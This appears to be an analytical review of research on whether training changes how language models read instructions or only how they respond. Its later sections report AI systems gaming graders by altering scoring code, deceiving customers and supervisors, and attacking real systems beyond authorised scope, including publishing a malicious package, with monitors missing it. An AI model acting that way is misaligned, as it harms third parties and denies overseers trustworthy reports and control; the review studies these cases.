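A changed policy makes the model less sensitive to what the user wants. Its rate of praise differs by only 17.5 percentage points between a request for faults and a request for encouragement, compared with 70 points in the base model. After a changed reading, the difference is still 70 points, and the model has only misclassified one phrase. The prediction for the "frank assessment" assumes that the new reading is tied to the words "honest opinion". If the new reading spread to synonyms, the rate for that request would also be 0.76. A policy tied only to "honest opinion"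 would still match the changed-reading column.

### Misleading and irrelevant instructions

In an early test of this kind, the meaning of an instruction often hardly mattered. For *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates for a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Some templates described the task correctly, some misleadingly described a different task (such as deciding whether the text was sports news), and some contained only an irrelevant remark, such as one about boiling bonito flakes. After training on a few examples, models did about as well with irrelevant templates as with correct ones. Results with misleading templates varied by model.

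A model could learn the task from the examples regardless of the template, so results without examples are better evidence of whether it follows the instruction. T0++, a model trained on a large collection of tasks with written instructions, scored 78% when the question in the template was whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper question. If it had been judging grammar, it would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%, because all the sentences were grammatical.

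Webson and Pavlick also compared models with and without instruction tuning. With 16 examples, the largest T5 model, which had no instruction tuning, did reliably better with proper templates than with either mildly or extremely misleading ones. T0 and T0++ are T5 models trained on instructions. T0 did no better with proper templates than with mildly misleading ones, and T0++ did no better with proper templates than with extremely misleading ones. Instruction tuning had raised scores while making them depend less on the instruction's content, much as in the changed-policy column of the table. But without examples, T0++ was the only model that did better with proper templates than with every other kind. T5 scored barely above chance, so it could not show such a difference.

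These conclusions relied on assumptions about how people would behave. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) then tested those assumptions using 597 responses from crowdworkers, each of whom saw one test item before some control items. In the misleading condition, the researchers chose sentences for which the stated task and the inference task had opposite answers, so each response showed which task the person had done.

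People followed misleading instructions and so scored badly on inference, and they did worse with no instruction than with a proper one. The earlier study had assumed both of these correctly, but its assumption about irrelevant remarks was wrong. After a remark about Middle English inflections, people still answered the inference question correctly 79% of the time, and four models scored between 67% and 83%. People apparently recognised that the remark was not an instruction and did the most natural task instead, so a model that does the same has not necessarily misunderstood anything.

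Misleading instructions are therefore the better test. When a template asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people scored 0 on inference because they answered the question they were asked, while T0++ and GPT-4 scored 1. Across all the misleading templates, GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern, but its results varied widely between templates.

### Training on instructions without their meaning

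Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, removed the meaning from instructions during training instead. They tuned a T5 model with 770 million weights on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. In one version, they reduced each classification task's description to a list of permitted answers and deleted the descriptions of most other tasks. The resulting model did almost as well as one trained and tested with the full descriptions.

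They also compared tuning with random guessing on classification tasks. The untuned model gave the exact answer 12.8% of the time, and training on one example per task raised this to 43%. A program that picked at random from the permitted answers scored 42.6%. The same training raised the share of the model's answers that were on the permitted list from 27% to 97%, so most of this early gain could have come from learning what an answer should look like, which is a change in response policy. With 200 examples per task the score reached 52%, so the model eventually learned something beyond the format.

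The experiment does not show that a model given full descriptions ignores them, because the model trained on stripped descriptions was also tested on stripped ones. In a separate check, Kung and Peng removed the descriptions only at test time from Alpaca, a model already tuned on varied instructions. Its score on tasks that require written answers fell from 44.4 to 34.8, so Alpaca was using the descriptions. They also acknowledge that some understanding of instructions may come from pretraining, which they did not study. The section on recovery tests covers training on responses without instructions, which takes this idea further.

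### Instructions that go against a habit

Later studies required answers that conflict with a model's usual behavior. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (2023) varied the words that models had to use as answers. Larger models generally did better when the words were natural or neutral, but results differed sharply between model families when the words went against expectation. *KCIF* (Murthy and Contractor, 2024) added simple instructions to multiple-choice tests, such as to change the case of the answer or increase a number. Performance fell by 40–50% in large models and sometimes by more than 80% in small ones.

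The cleanest recent version is by Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*. They tested five tuned Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 to 27 billion weights, on three datasets for each of three tasks. For each item they changed only the opening instruction. The unusual instruction asked for a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, the opposite sentiment of a text, or twice the answer to a sum. Their failure rate counts only items the model gets right under the ordinary instruction, and gives the percentage on which it repeats the ordinary answer anyway:

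| Weights | Choose a wrong option (RACE-Middle) | Give the opposite sentiment (Rotten Tomatoes) | Double the answer (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 25.1 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

The smallest model answered 70% of the RACE-Middle questions correctly, but nearly always repeated those answers when told to choose a wrong option. The largest model usually complied, but did worse than the 9-billion-parameter model at doubling. The smallest model's 60.7% for doubling means little because it initially solved fewer than 9% of the 180 sums.

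The models differ in size, and all had been tuned, so the results do not show what tuning changed. The models also could not work anything out in writing. For the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, Farajidizaji and Raina took the answer from the scores for the first token, so the network had to find the right answer and choose a different one in one step. Some of the failures may therefore reflect the limit on computation that Millière and Rathkopf describe, rather than a misreading of the instruction or a habit.

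Wording also mattered. Each instruction came in three versions with the same meaning. On a set of financial sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the versions, so it's hard to say that this model either understands the instruction or doesn't.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) suggests that thinking before answering can help a model follow instructions that go against habits learned in fine-tuning. Its 1,012 questions ask, for example, for deliberately wrong answers or for code without comments. On the English questions, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 54% and the version that answers directly scored 40%. For deliberately wrong answers, the scores were 58% and 22%. We would expect these gains if thinking lets a model override a habit, but the two versions also had different training. The thinking version did much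 worse in a category called question correction, scoring 6% against 35%.

### Implied meaning

The best candidate for behavioural evidence that training changed a model's understanding comes from tests of *implicature*, which is what a speaker conveys without literally saying it. If Esther invites Juan to a party and he replies "I have to work", he means no. When a model is asked what Juan meant, its answer states an interpretation of his reply, and there is no obvious way for a habit of pleasing the user to affect that answer.

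*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 600 such exchanges. A model was correct if it assigned a higher probability to the exchange followed by the right interpretation ("yes" or "no") than to the exchange followed by the wrong one. People averaged 86%. Without examples, no base model did better than 61%, while most models tuned on a wide variety of individual instructions scored 70% or more.

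Cohere made its command model by tuning its base model on instructions, so the two can be compared directly. Without examples in the prompt, the tuned model scored 60.2% and the base model 58.5%. With five examples, they scored 75.4% and 65.1%. When Ruis and colleagues gave the examples random labels, the tuned model did no worse, so the examples had mainly shown it the answer format. In the test without examples, a format problem had hidden most of the difference between the models.

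Ruis and colleagues concluded that pretraining alone had not yet produced this ability. But in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) repeated the test without examples on newer base models, and three sizes of OLMo-2 scored between 70% and 76%, about as well as many of the earlier tuned models.

Yu and colleagues also tracked the effect of later training, using a new set of 1,300 items. Each item gives two replies with similar content but different tones, and the model explains why a speaker might choose one over the other. GPT-4.1 judged the explanations and chose those from preference-trained models over those from base models in 80–90% of comparisons. Preference training may have improved the models' grasp of the speaker's intention, or it may have taught them to write explanations that a judge prefers. Supervised tuning did not always help. The largest OLMo-2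 base model beat its supervised version 57% to 43%.

Some studies use shorter answers, which leave less room for style. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave 17 models stories in which somebody moves an object, with or without its owner seeing. The model completes either "she thinks the book is in the" or "she goes to get the book from the". The right answer is the same for both, but "thinks" made models more accurate when the owner's belief was false and less accurate when it was true. This effect arose during pretraining. Instruction tuning partly reduced it, and further training for reasoning increased it. The effect isn't clearly a mistake, because people's answers show a similar one. Saying that someone "thinks" something often hints that it may be false, so a change intended to affect only the wording also changed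 what the sentence implied.

### A possible change of reading

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, come closest to measuring a change of reading across training stages. "Some boys play" normally implies that not all of them do, although strictly it is true even if they all play. Both readings are acceptable, so the test measures which one a model prefers. For OLMo-3, they recorded how often each checkpoint chose the implied meaning without any thinking. The last column gives accuracy on the indirect answers that Ruis and colleagues had used:

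| Stage | "Some" implies "not all" | "Or" implies "not both" | "Good" implies "not excellent", and similar | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75.6% | 74.7% | 39.5% | 67.0% |
| Supervised tuning on reasoning | 39.7% | 50.5% | 5.3% | 76.8% |
| Preference tuning | 53.8% | 48.5% | 4.6% | 75.1% |
| Final reinforcement learning | 32.1% | 42.4% | 4.4% | 74.7% |

Training made this model read "some" and "or" more literally, but it also got better at indirect answers, so it had not simply lost the ability to infer what people mean. Reinforcement learning on mathematics directly from the base model left the figure for "some" at 78.2%. In another family, Tülu-3, the figure fell from 46.2% to 14.1% during preference tuning. It rose from 41.0% to 85.9% in a Qwen model trained on another model's reasoning.

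A changed reading would produce this pattern, but so could a growing preference for the word "no". In the standard format of this test, "yes" is the implied reading and "no" is the literal one, so such a preference would lower the first three columns together. It would affect the indirect answers less, because the correct response there is sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no". When Kou and colleagues studied the effect of thinking, they tried a three-way choice without "yes" and "no", and the literal shift appeared in 21 of 24 models, but their figures for the training stages come from one fixed prompt.

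The experiments on thinking also show that the same weights can produce both readings of "some". Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at various points in its reasoning and made it answer. It chose the implied meaning, "not all", 35.8% of the time with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% after its full reasoning. So a tuned model that reads "some" literally may still be able to infer "not all", and training may have changed only which reading it usually chooses.

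Deliberately training a model on implied meaning can also leave its other abilities nearly unchanged. *PragReST* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way, and the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 71.6% to 70.7%.

### Not understood, or overridden

When a model behaves the same way after its instruction changes, it may not have understood the new instruction, or it may have understood it and followed a habit anyway. When the smallest Qwen3.5 model was told to choose a wrong answer, it repeated the correct one on 95.7% of the RACE-Middle questions it could answer correctly. Either explanation could account for this result. Farajidizaji and Raina say that their measure shows when models fail to follow an instruction but not why.

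Webson and Pavlick argued that models could not simply be ignoring the templates, because some kinds of template led to better results than others. This rules out a model that never uses the instruction, but not one that registers the instruction and whose answers it affects only slightly.

Success on these tests is more informative than failure. If a model reliably gives the opposite sentiment when asked to, and the true one otherwise, it must be distinguishing the two instructions. When a model fails, researchers can give it extra help, but success with that help is ambiguous too. In *DRInQ* (2026), prompts that countered common errors or guided the model through the inference raised gpt-5-nano's accuracy on implied meaning from 41% to 73%. The prompts may have supplied an interpretation the model had missed, or weakened a habit that kept it from using one it already had. Asking the model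 a comprehension question about the original request could help distinguish these explanations.

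## Tests that ask for the interpretation by a second route

Researchers can also keep the request the same and ask for the model's interpretation through a different kind of output. In the poem example, the tuned model would see the same poem and the same request for an honest opinion, but would do something other than reply to the poet. As with the second question discussed earlier, these other outputs should change if training changed how the model interprets the request, but not if it changed only how the model replies to poets.

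### Four ways to ask

A researcher could ask the model to paraphrase the request. The model can then give an interpretation the researcher hadn't thought of, but someone has to decide whether a paraphrase such as "she wants thoughts on her poem" means critique or encouragement. A forced choice between those two readings is easier to score, but it puts both into the model's context.

The researcher can also ask the model whether someone else's reply does what the user asked, as the teacher did in the first section, so that the model isn't judging its own reply. Another test replaces the question with an unfinished story. For example, the story might describe a woman who sends a friend her poem and asks for an honest opinion, and end with "was hoping that he would". The researcher then compares the probabilities the model assigns to "point out the faults" and "say something kind" as the next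 words. This test suits base models best, since they may continue a question instead of answering it.

Training may also have changed the policy behind any of these outputs, so it helps to choose outputs that differ from each other and from anything the training rewarded.

### Probabilities and prompted answers

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tested how well a model's answers to questions match the probabilities it assigns. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model gives some probability to "are" and some to "is". A researcher can read these probabilities directly, or can quote the words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways.

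Four experiments compared probabilities measured directly from six models in the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families with the models' answers to questions. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, choose between a plausible and an absurd ending (such as "arrow" or "interview" for what an archer releases), and judge the grammar of sentences singly and in pairs. Direct probabilities gave the best results in nearly every case. The more a question differed from plain next-word prediction, the more weakly the answers correlated with the direct measurements.

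These results support the earlier point that asking a model about grammar adds a task demand. Hu and Levy suggest that if models have a competence, it lies in the probabilities they assign to sentences, and that their answers to prompts are performance. They also discuss Roni Katzir's argument that a model's behaviour can be equated with its competence because extra time does not help a model recover from an error the way it helps a person.

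A tuned model that paraphrases the poet's request wrongly may have misread it, or may just be bad at paraphrasing. Probabilities do not directly show how the model read the request either, because the probability of praise at the start of the assistant's reply is itself the response policy. They are useful only when they come from a text where that policy has no obvious role, such as the story about the friend.

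### When two routes disagree

These tests assume that a model which interprets something one way will show that interpretation in several outputs. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) found that this assumption often fails. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to complete an ABAB poem, it supplied "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it recognised that they don't.

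Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways, which well-chosen questions can rule out. A model may misunderstand in ways that the questions were not designed to catch. The seven models they tested gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they reported failure rates of 0.55 for classifying examples of it and 0.40 each for producing and editing them.

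The scoring has attracted criticism because readers can mistake the first figure for the share of wrong answers. The researchers doubled the classification error rate so that random guessing would score 1, and the models misclassified about 28% of the examples. A correct definition also probably doesn't guarantee understanding even in people, since students memorise definitions they can't apply. The study gives examples of mistakes that an informed person would not make, but no human error rate for comparison.

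In another test, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it fit the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled these scores as well. Without the doubling, GPT-4o disagreed with itself 32% of the time, the reasoning model o3-mini 1%, and the models overall 11%. When models wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers, the grades were wrong about 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. That holds only if none of the disagreements are slips, meaning errors a model makes despite understanding the concept. For example, a model may know what a rhyme scheme is but fail to follow one because it must choose a word before it has worked out the rhyme.

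For the poem, a disagreement between two outputs of the tuned model is not enough to show that training changed a policy, because the base model's outputs may have disagreed just as often. Researchers need to take both measurements on both models and see which ones training changed.

More measurements of each model also help. When Mancoridis and colleagues required four correct classifications as well as a correct definition, the share of concepts on which models passed a further set of ten questions rose from 0.19 to 0.40, though models still failed on most concepts.

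### Claims and beliefs before and after training

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared two outputs before and after preference training. Their title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word, a statement made without regard for its truth. In their simulated shop, a customer wants a product with a particular feature but can see only the prices, while the assistant has a table of features. The cheapest product may have the feature or lack it, or the table may not say. The training rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. It had a large effect on how often Llama-3-8b told customers that the feature was present:

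| What the assistant's table shows | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also put the matter to the model as a multiple-choice question and treated the probability of its first answer token as its belief. They concluded that the model had not become confused about the truth so much as "uncommitted to reporting it". To measure this, they defined an index

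BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where p is the belief that a statement is true, y is 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if it claims the opposite, and r is the correlation between them. The index rose by 0.285 after training.

This index can rise without the model becoming indifferent to the truth. Suppose the model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims the feature is present whenever its belief exceeds 0.5. The index is then 0.13. If the threshold drops to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, although belief still determines every claim.

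The figures in the table suggest both that the model's claims followed the facts less closely than before and that it made positive claims on much less evidence. In signal detection terms, its sensitivity (d′) to whether a product had the feature fell from about 2.3 to 1.5, and its criterion (c) fell from about 0 to −1.2.

This is good evidence that training changed what the model claimed more than what it believed, if the multiple-choice answers are a fair measure of belief. Those answers also come from the trained model, but they are quite unlike the sales conversations that training rewarded. The experiment is weaker evidence of how the model interpreted the customer's question. A model could believe that the phone has no 5G and still interpret "Does it have 5G?" as a request for reassurance. To test for this, the researchers would have had to ask the model what the customer wanted to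 know.

### Asking a model that gamed its task

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) comes closer to asking a model about the request itself. METR, which tests the abilities of advanced AI models, found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes gamed programming tasks, for example by altering the code that scored its work. After o3 had produced a plan to game a task, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10.

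All ten answers were about one plan, so they show that o3 answered consistently about that plan, but not how common the answer was across tasks. METR reports that on many other tasks o3 seemed aware that it was cheating, but that on some it reliably answered that its actions fit the user's intentions. METR does not give the number of tasks in each group. In the second group, o3 may have misunderstood what the user wanted, or it may have been defending what it had already done.

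METR also changed the instructions on one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still planned to game the task in 14 of 20 attempts. If o3 had misunderstood what counted as a solution, clearer instructions should have helped. The results therefore suggest that it understood the instructions and disregarded them, at least on this task, although METR acknowledges that the scientific setting was contrived and that o3 may have noticed.

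METR mentions a historical case in which a game-playing AI could not have known that it was exploiting the rules, because it had no general knowledge of how people meant the game to be played. Ignorance is a much less plausible explanation for o3's behavior. But METR studied a finished model, so its results do not show whether training had changed how o3 interpreted instructions, how it responded to them, or both.

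### Teaching the model who wants what

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) reversed the design in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They taught models that different parties wanted different things and measured which party the models served. One party was the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning.

They taught these preferences through thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on this set and another copy on a set with the preferences exchanged, then gave both copies programming tasks. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

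gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. The researchers usually converted the shares to log-odds first, because an effect can be hard to see when a share is already near 0 or 1.

It was a mistake for earlier experiments to describe only one party's preference at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and used comprehensions. It still had a policy of serving the leadership, but its belief about what they wanted had changed. Putting two parties in direct conflict removes this explanation.

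To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party, and the method usually identified that party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader.

They then studied four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the grader's advantage over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase in the grader's advantage was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

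One task asked the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but the model could then complete its work only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the documents swapped these preferences. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

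Both checkpoints had learned the same preferences, so the natural explanation is that training made the model give more weight to the grader's. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, and found none sufficient. However, their evidence comes from a single training run, and fine-tuning on the documents could have changed more than the intended beliefs.

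Reinforcement learning may have changed how the model interprets requests, not only how it responds. A late checkpoint may interpret any programming request as a graded exercise, in which doing what is asked means getting a high score. By contrast, the model's reasoning in one transcript mentioned the leadership's view of broken promises and described its own plan as "explicit deception", which looks much more like disregard than misunderstanding. But the researchers selected that transcript as an illustration. Asking each checkpoint what the supervisor had wanted would help show whether its interpretation had changed.

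### Misunderstanding or disregard in real incidents

The same question arose in 2026 after Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In July, Anthropic, which develops Claude, disclosed three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In a September assessment, which added a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

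In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. Investigators showed the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise that the evidence was real, but this doesn't prove that it did so during the incident.

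The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250, out of nearly 1,900, the share had fallen to about 15%, even though the model kept receiving evidence that the systems were real. If these answers reflect the model's interpretation, that interpretation shifted in the direction that made it easier to continue.

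A more direct test changed the evidence just before the model committed to publishing the package. Stronger signs of a real network raised the share of continuations that mentioned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went ahead with publishing stayed at about 45%. The model seems to have disregarded the possibility that the target was real.

But when a line explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. Its policy may have been to proceed unless it was certain that the target was real. A model with that policy would respond to an explicit statement but ignore less direct signs, which would be reckless even if it was sincerely unsure.

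A reminder to stay within the named systems also worked only briefly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last in its context and 40% of the time when three turns of its own activity followed. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The model evidently could understand the restriction, so misunderstanding the words does not explain why the effect faded.

The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth had a different mix of causes. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised a real company but assumed that the test covered it, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. Its main error was about permission, though it was also careless not to check.

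An unreleased research model stopped when it recognised that its target was a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point. It always stopped when investigators inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and never stopped when they inserted one that the internet was simulated. Its actions closely followed its stated interpretation, so the problem was in how it reached that interpretation. In its reasoning about whether the internet was real, the model treated 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real network, whereas a separate copy judged that 66% did.

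Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. They correspond roughly to a distorted reading and a bad policy, but they are hard to separate if the drive to finish a task distorts the reading. It is also unclear which fault later training reduced. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated.

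### How far to trust the answers

Training may have shaped a model's self-reports as much as the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question and in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. The effect is modest, but the model's reading of the evidence should not depend on who sees the answer.

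When Højmark and colleagues stated the parties' preferences in the prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. It therefore chose in the users' favour while aiming to please the grader. This problem is partly why the researchers taught the preferences through documents instead.

Written reasoning has similar weaknesses, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to elicit such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So at least some of those actions came without any stated reasoning about the grader.

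A model's written reasoning can also mislead its readers. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in such reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic still says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That experience is a reasonable consideration, but Anthropic's July error came from taking the same kind of evidence at face value.

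A question may create the interpretation the model reports. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from a direct question about the real internet. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1–2% or less when investigators asked why it was proceeding anyway. The research model shifted in the opposite direction when told that it had treated the evidence one-sidedly. It conceded at least part of the point every time, and in 28% of answers it changed its mind about whether the internet was real. It may have recognised its mistake or accepted an interpretation the question supplied.

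METR's question to o3 has this problem too. Asking whether a plan fits the user's intention can prompt the model to make a comparison it may not have made when it wrote the plan. Asking the same question about honest plans would be a useful control, because if o3 answered "no" to those as well, its ten answers would mean very little.

Asking a fresh copy of the model that sees only the original request removes the pressure to justify earlier conduct. But a fresh copy has not spent hours working on the task, and the gap between 79% and 1% for Mythos 5 suggests that the same model can treat the same evidence very differently after doing that work.

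## What can be recovered, and how cheaply

Suppose a researcher trains the tuned model on ten frank reviews of poems, and it then criticises other poems in detail and mostly correctly. Ten reviews contain far too little information to teach it what makes a poem bad, so it could probably already judge poems. A *recovery test* applies this reasoning by measuring how little prompting, steering or retraining brings back a missing behaviour. Likewise, if a very small change makes a base model answer requests, most of what it needs to answer them probably came from pretraining.

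### Learning from answers without questions

Kung and Peng found that models tuned on stripped-down task descriptions did almost as well as models tuned on full ones. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained on 1,030 answers with every instruction replaced by an empty string. This training could teach only p(y), the general distribution of good responses, and not p(y | x), how a response depends on its instruction.

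Two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, were trained this way. Another language model then compared each one's answers to new requests with answers from a normally tuned version of the same base model, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The response-trained Llama won 43.3% of the time, while the original base model won 2.4%. For OLMo the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. OLMo is the more convincing case because its developers, unlike those of the later Olmo 3, had not deliberately included instruction data before the tuning stage.

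Some responses began by repeating the question, and the model could have learned the connection from those. But they made up fewer than a tenth of the responses, and OLMo still won 43.3% of the time after the researchers removed most of the repetitions.

A further test suggests that base models can already match responses to instructions. Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of unrelated instructions and checked whether a model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than the other instruction's response. The Llama base model did so 80.4% of the time and its tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. But the base models gave other continuations an even higher probability than the right response. After "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", for example, a base model may write "Give me a recipe for cake". Training on responses makes answers in general more probable,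 and the model's existing associations then make the right answer more probable than the others.

This looks like a change in how the model responds, with the base model already understanding the instructions. However, the matching test is coarse. Topic alone is enough to favor a tiramisu recipe over an essay about the names of US states, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model reads "honest opinion" as a request for criticism or for comfort. The base model may also read the tiramisu request as one item in a list, and training on responses may have changed that reading.

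*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) reports similar results with four newer base models. The models also learned to refuse unsafe requests from examples of refusals alone, and putting a few responses in a base model's prompt got it to follow instructions without any training. But training with instructions still helped the models follow details. On a test that splits each request into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of them after training on instruction-response pairs and 69% after training on responses only. For Gemma-2-9B the figures were 79% and 74%. One request was for exam questions followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons, and the response-trained model put the keywords first and used commas. Training on pairs may have improved the models' understanding of such details, or taught them to act on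 details they already understood.

### Narrow training and three rules

Even the responses need not be suitable. Hewitt and colleagues also trained each base model on a single kind of task and measured its win rate on general requests:

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
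| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only to write poems from their titles could explain in prose how the US states got their names. The mathematics model also answered most requests normally, although it often ended its answers with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did. The chess model, however, produced almost nothing but chess games.

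The researchers then dispensed with training and multiplied the base model's probabilities by those from three handwritten rules:

p(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x)

Here w is the next token and x is the text so far. One rule makes the answer more likely to end as it gets longer. Another penalises tokens that the answer has already used. The third raises or lowers the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For instance, it makes "I" and "We" less likely because base models often used them to begin needless refusals. With all three rules, Llama won 24.4% of the time. It won 10.4% without the ending rule, 14.3% without the repetition rule, and 16.3% without the 15-token rule.

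This result is the strongest evidence here about the base model's understanding of instructions. The rules don't depend on the request or change the weights, so the network computes exactly the same activations over the user's words as before. Any understanding that guided those answers was therefore already in the base model. However, the 24.4% win rate is still well below 50%, and better understanding could account for some of the difference.

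### A thin layer over old capabilities

Hewitt and colleagues had to infer what their base models could do, but Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built small models with known capabilities for *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They compiled some directly from computer programs and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, they first trained a model to count certain letters, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that often or always contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one. Models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining tended to rely on this pattern and did badly on strings without it.

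Jain and colleagues call the added step a *wrapper*. If f is the old capability, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is a small transformation such as adding one. When they fine-tuned with a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons afterwards restored the model's ability to count a's and damaged its new ability to count b's. A probe could still find the number of a's in the activations. Higher learning rates sometimes changed the underlying computation instead of adding a wrapper.

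When trained on their original task again, models with plenty of early practice at counting b's recovered the old ability within 100 to 1,000 steps, while models with little practice took about 3,000. A comparison model that had previously learned only to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

A similar experiment used small language models that write children's stories. The researchers trained the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to start again. One version had fallen to twists in 12% of its stories, the same as a control model whose pretraining had contained no twists:

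| Steps of retraining | Trained to stop | Never trained on twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Both models ended up writing twists, so only the early difference in speed suggests that the first had kept the ability. The samples were probably small, since nearly all the percentages in this experiment are close to multiples of one sixteenth.

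### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues, who assembled the 1,030 examples that Hewitt and colleagues later used, proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. Critics replied that scores on many tasks keep rising long after the first few examples. The dispute was hard to settle because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely.

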